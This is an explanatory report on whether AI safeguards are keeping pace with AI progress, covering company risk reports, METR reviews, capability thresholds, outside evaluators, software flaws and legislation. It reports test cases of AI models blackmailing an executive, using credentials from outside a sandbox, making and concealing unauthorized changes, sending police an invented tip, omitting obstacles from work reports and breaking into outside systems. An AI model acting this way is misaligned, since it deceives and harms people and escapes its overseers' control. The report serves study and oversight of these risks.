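Safety researchers also learn a lot from real systems. Amodei himself says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, which left little to study. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, releasing AI gradually lets people find problems, such as the Hugging Face attack, while they are still small.

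That works if people hear about the problems and have time to fix them before a more capable system arrives, and neither is certain. WVIA quotes Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, who says that outsiders depend on AI companies to investigate their own systems thoroughly and report the results honestly, and that recent incidents show the companies doing neither.

Learning from mistakes also requires being able to recover from them, as people can from most disasters. In an MIT survey that Semafor describes, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and economies recover from losses of that size. A government that lost control to AI systems might never regain it, so people can't rely on learning from the first such loss how to prevent it.

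#### Rules that come too early

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky warns that regulation written before people understand the risks could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. But he also thinks research could easily take decades to reach a mature understanding of those risks.

He proposes developing safeguards the way AI companies develop products. A company publishes a rough commitment, such as stronger security once its models reach a certain ability, and keeps revising it as it finds problems. This gets some protection in place early. But a company can also loosen the commitment when revising it, so outsiders have to watch what changes.

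Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change, also argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. If they are right, measures designed to restrain superintelligence could make things much worse. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

Some measures make sense whether or not the risks prove serious. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend that the United States now build the ability to slow automated AI research, without deciding yet whether to use it. They look for policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated.

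### What a delay would cost

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year. If very capable AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is extremely optimistic, then delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. The world has just over 8 billion people, so by this rough calculation the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. People who put the danger at 50% will easily believe that a year could do that, but people who think the danger is negligible, or that companies would waste the year, won't.

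#### Rivals

A slowdown in one country may let another take the lead. Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. He proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. He believes this would widen America's lead over the next three to five years, leaving it room to slow down.

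The same measures could make an agreement with China harder to reach. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Chinese technology commentator calls it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to restrict China. The two aims are in tension, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT treaties while they were rivals.

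Racing may not protect the American lead over China. Christiano argues that if American companies keep developing AI without better security, China will steal their most powerful systems. In that case, a pause to improve security could help the United States.

### False alarms

If experts keep warning of disaster within the next year and nothing happens, people may stop listening. That would be harmful because the next warning might be correct.

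But a quiet year doesn't prove a warning wrong. If there were a 10% chance of disaster every year, there would still be a 59% chance of five quiet years in a row. Someone who initially thought that level of risk and no risk were equally likely should still give the 10% risk a 37% chance of being real after those five years. Zvi makes the same point about 2027. He thinks people who warn about it should lose some credibility if nothing happens, but only about as much as the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won.

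This defense works only for people who give probabilities. It doesn't help someone who says that disaster is certain next year and turns out to be wrong.

### Whether anyone can choose the pace

Most forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but companies and governments could choose to. Sacks is right that a company doesn't need permission to slow down, and two companies have briefly done so. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety.

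Competition makes longer delays much harder. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company waits, its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. A company may agree that everyone should slow down and still not want to go first. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

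Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic adds to the pressure on other companies to race by trying to stay among the leaders. Anthropic does this so that the others will copy its safety practices.

Laws could remove the disadvantage of waiting first by making every company wait, but Amodei worries that they take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He now wants Congress to give the government power to halt dangerous projects, and to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is at most about an eighth of the extra year or two that he thinks safety research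 could use.

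## Evidence on whether safeguards are keeping pace

No single measurement shows whether safeguards are keeping pace with AI. A safeguard is late if it arrives after the danger it should prevent, and it is falling behind if the delay keeps growing. Testing either claim requires two quantities in the same unit, such as how many software flaws people find each month and how many they fix. Many public arguments instead compare a doubling time with the date of a law, and it isn't obvious what that comparison means.

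The evidence that safeguards are lagging is clearest for assurance, meaning what a company can offer to show that its AI is safe. The record in computer security is mixed. In cryptography, some replacements were ready before AI found weaknesses in the older methods.

### What companies can show about their own models

Anthropic regularly publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that there was little risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Five months later, METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was "generally clearly represented", though it wanted more analysis in places.

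METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. Some of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

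In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

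That reasoning makes the low rating temporary. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that precautions would probably limit the harm. As AI improves, the first claim gets weaker, so the other two have to get stronger to keep the risk at the same level. If METR is right, those two claims are not yet strong enough to support the low rating on their own.

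Outside reviews also arrive late. Anthropic's August report covered events up to July 15. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date and its review of the automated research section 113 days after it. METR most recently estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in about 110 days, which is close to both delays. Anthropic also finished training three more models between July and October.

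Anthropic's safety policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If reports come six months apart and each review appears three and a half months after the period it covers, the newest reviewed evidence will sometimes be more than nine months old. At the current rate, AI would become able to complete tasks about six times as long in that time.

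Faster reviews would help only if evaluators knew what to look for. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that plans for outsiders to verify companies' safety claims are advancing faster than the science. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to disprove.

### Thresholds for AI that speeds up research

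Several AI companies have defined levels of ability that call for extra precautions or serve as a warning. Pistillo and colleagues quote one of Anthropic's thresholds as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It applies if the company observes or expects such progress.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. METR concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

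According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic announced that it may soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its amended S-1, a securities filing dated November 10, the company said it had already met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the July models had crossed the threshold, the company said so almost four months late.

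Anthropic also decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released that month, did not trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi objects that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this so soon after METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled. The decision and the filing may be consistent, since a company can expect a speed-up that its current model doesn't provide.

Other companies have reached different verdicts. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google says Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of its thresholds for automated AI research, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Each company sets its own thresholds, so these verdicts don't show which company is closest to automating its research.

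Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily slow a company down. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and additional alignment checks. In its earlier safety policy, Anthropic committed to slow or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for dropping these commitments in the third version, and that Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Zvi regards the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. A company can still warn the public by promptly announcing that it has crossed a threshold.

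### How newer models behave in tests

Newer models behave much better on some safety tests. In one artificial scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs, while several later Claude models never did, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), a Brazilian news report.

Anthropic also tests whether models use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These figures are good evidence that models don't inevitably behave worse as they become more capable.

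The number of violations depends on how much a model is used as well as on its violation rate. If a company gave Mythos 5.2 about 13 times as much of this kind of work as it had given Mythos 5, it would expect the same number of violations. Each one might also do more damage, because a more capable model can do more with a stolen password.

Anthropic wrote in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The company warns that models may have done better on the blackmail test because they already knew about it. Even without that problem, finding no blackmail in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%.

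Researchers have also found new problems as the old ones faded. In one simulated research project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. The researchers chose scenarios likely to reveal failures, so the model may not behave this way in ordinary use. But in a test that involved real websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which ended up in a spam folder.

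Some evidence suggests that test results carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often think about what a test is checking. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, even though one might expect them to behave better when they suspect a test. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores seem useful for comparing models, even if they don't give the exact rate of bad behavior.

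OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Zvi thinks that flat scores mean safety is losing ground, because more capable models pose a greater challenge and tests become more misleading over time. He may be right, but the scores alone don't establish this, because his argument depends on how much safety a stronger model needs.

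The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models are getting harder to oversee. Anthropic has acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

### Using safeguards that already exist

Some failures happen because a company doesn't apply a safeguard it already has. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Amodei says they are strict enough that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters weren't running on conversations with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Preventing this failure required someone to check where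 the filters were switched on. Faster research wouldn't have helped, since the filters already worked.

Companies can also take months to discover that something has gone wrong. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic did not find a fourth, which happened in January, until August (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

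Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious. The seven-month delay is strong evidence that detection was too slow, but the wider search suggests that a company can improve detection quickly once it decides to. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while collecting material to share with METR, so outside scrutiny had already proved useful.

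### Outside evaluators

Evaluators have more access than they did a year ago. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

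The review terms have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report, although it didn't redact anything. Under the new arrangement, it can require narrow redactions but can't block publication.

Security professionals disagree about how much six independent researchers with employee-level access to Anthropic can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the test will be whether their number grows as the models improve.

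Nobody has published the share of important safety decisions that the six evaluators examine before Anthropic acts on them. That share would be a better measure than the ratio of evaluators to the 30,000 AI agents working at the company, because evaluators don't need to follow every agent and can use AI to search records.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, says the nonprofit has struggled to hire enough researchers despite raising money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's access to AI companies' systems also depends on the companies' consent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this arrangement as far less independent than that of bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compared it.

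### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI is finding software flaws faster than people are fixing them, at least on Anthropic's public list of flaws its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed.

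Both numbers count flaws, so the comparison is better than most, but it doesn't show how long a repair takes. When reports grow quickly, most of them are recent. If the total doubled every month and every repair took four and a half months, only about 4% would be fixed, even if maintainers were working as quickly as ever. The backlog would still grow, and attackers could look for the same flaws. Some maintainers may also have made repairs that nobody has marked on the list.

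Large companies can speed up their security fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time probably can't do the same.

Software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, but the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The 2026 share could still rise, because attackers may not have got to the newest flaws yet.

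#### An attack that people feared

In October, security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people expected attacks to outpace the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after PHP's developers released emergency fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

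The episode shows that defenders can sometimes act in time, even when AI helped find the flaw. The precautions may be the reason so little happened, so the outcome doesn't show that the fear was exaggerated. This is also only one well-publicized case, and a flaw in less familiar software might not get the same response.

#### Holding back a model

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited until June to make them generally available, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave selected partners access so they could improve their defenses. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead over competitors by waiting, and that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available.

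This four-month delay is one of the best examples of a company holding a release for a safeguard, and it lasted longer than the length of tasks AI can complete now takes to double. Zvi appreciates the costly steps Amodei lists, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to take several of them. A company may not wait as long next time if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

### A safeguard that was ready early

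In 2016, the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers, and it published its first standards in August 2024. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

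So the replacement was ready more than two years before AI found the problem. NIST works slowly, but it started early, even though nobody could predict when the danger would arrive. NIST was also somewhat lucky, because it was preparing for quantum computers rather than for AI that is good at mathematics.

The new standards protect only those who use them, and the companies and most of the internet haven't finished switching. The standards' security also isn't certain. In November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on mathematical problems related to the ones the standards rely on. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break the standards but expects it to improve, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

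### Laws and international agreements

Lawmaking is slow compared with recent AI progress. The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow during several legislative periods if it doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate, or every 3.6 months, its latest.

| Measure | Period | Length | Growth at seven months | Growth at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 40 months | About 50-fold | About 2,200-fold |
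| Delay the European Commission proposed for many high-risk uses | August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 months | 5-fold | 22-fold |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| UN Secretary-General's goal for a global framework | November 2026 to November 2027 | 12 months | 3-fold | 10-fold |

These multiples compare unlike quantities. A tenfold increase in task length isn't a tenfold increase in danger, and a law doesn't become less effective each time AI improves. A rule that companies must report serious incidents works as well for a model that can complete month-long tasks as for one that can complete hour-long tasks. Laws go out of date fastest when they depend on a technical detail, such as the computing power used in training.

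A better test is whether rules take effect before the technology they cover is in wide use. By this test, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, were clearly late. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no specific rules for these models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. The Commission could fine companies for breaking them only from August 2026.

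The proposed delay to the high-risk rules is limited evidence about safeguards against catastrophic risk, because those rules mostly cover uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. These uses matter to the people affected but have little to do with losing control of AI.

California acted faster. SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect about a year after it was introduced. But Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in September 2024, and counted from that bill's introduction, the process took almost two years. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

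Congress had passed no comparable law by November 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and a less drastic bill, the Frontier Act, was also before Congress. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would override some state laws. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Zvi doubts that the draft was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

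Countries and companies have reached international agreements quickly when the agreements required little of them. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

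Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is less than a third of the time the EU needed for its law, and many more governments would be involved. Those governments have not accepted the deadline he requested, so missing it would show that they are slow to agree but not that they broke a promise.

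### Grades and research effort

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade the safety practices of leading AI companies. In its *AI Safety Index*, the best overall grade was a C in December 2024 and a C+ a year later. In the later edition, no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

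The grades suggest that experts see little improvement in preparation for the most serious risks. They can't show whether companies are falling behind, because the criteria and the list of companies have changed between editions and there is no standard way to compare a grade with a model's abilities. The December 2025 grades also predate most of the changes described here, including the embedded evaluators.

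Bengio and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The estimate leaves out AI companies' unpublished safety work. The low share shows that most academic researchers work on other things, but nobody knows what share would be enough. The share also doesn't show whether safety research is growing, because it would stay the same if safety research and AI research as a whole both doubled.

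Computing power might be a better measure, since companies have to divide it between safety research, new models and customers. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.
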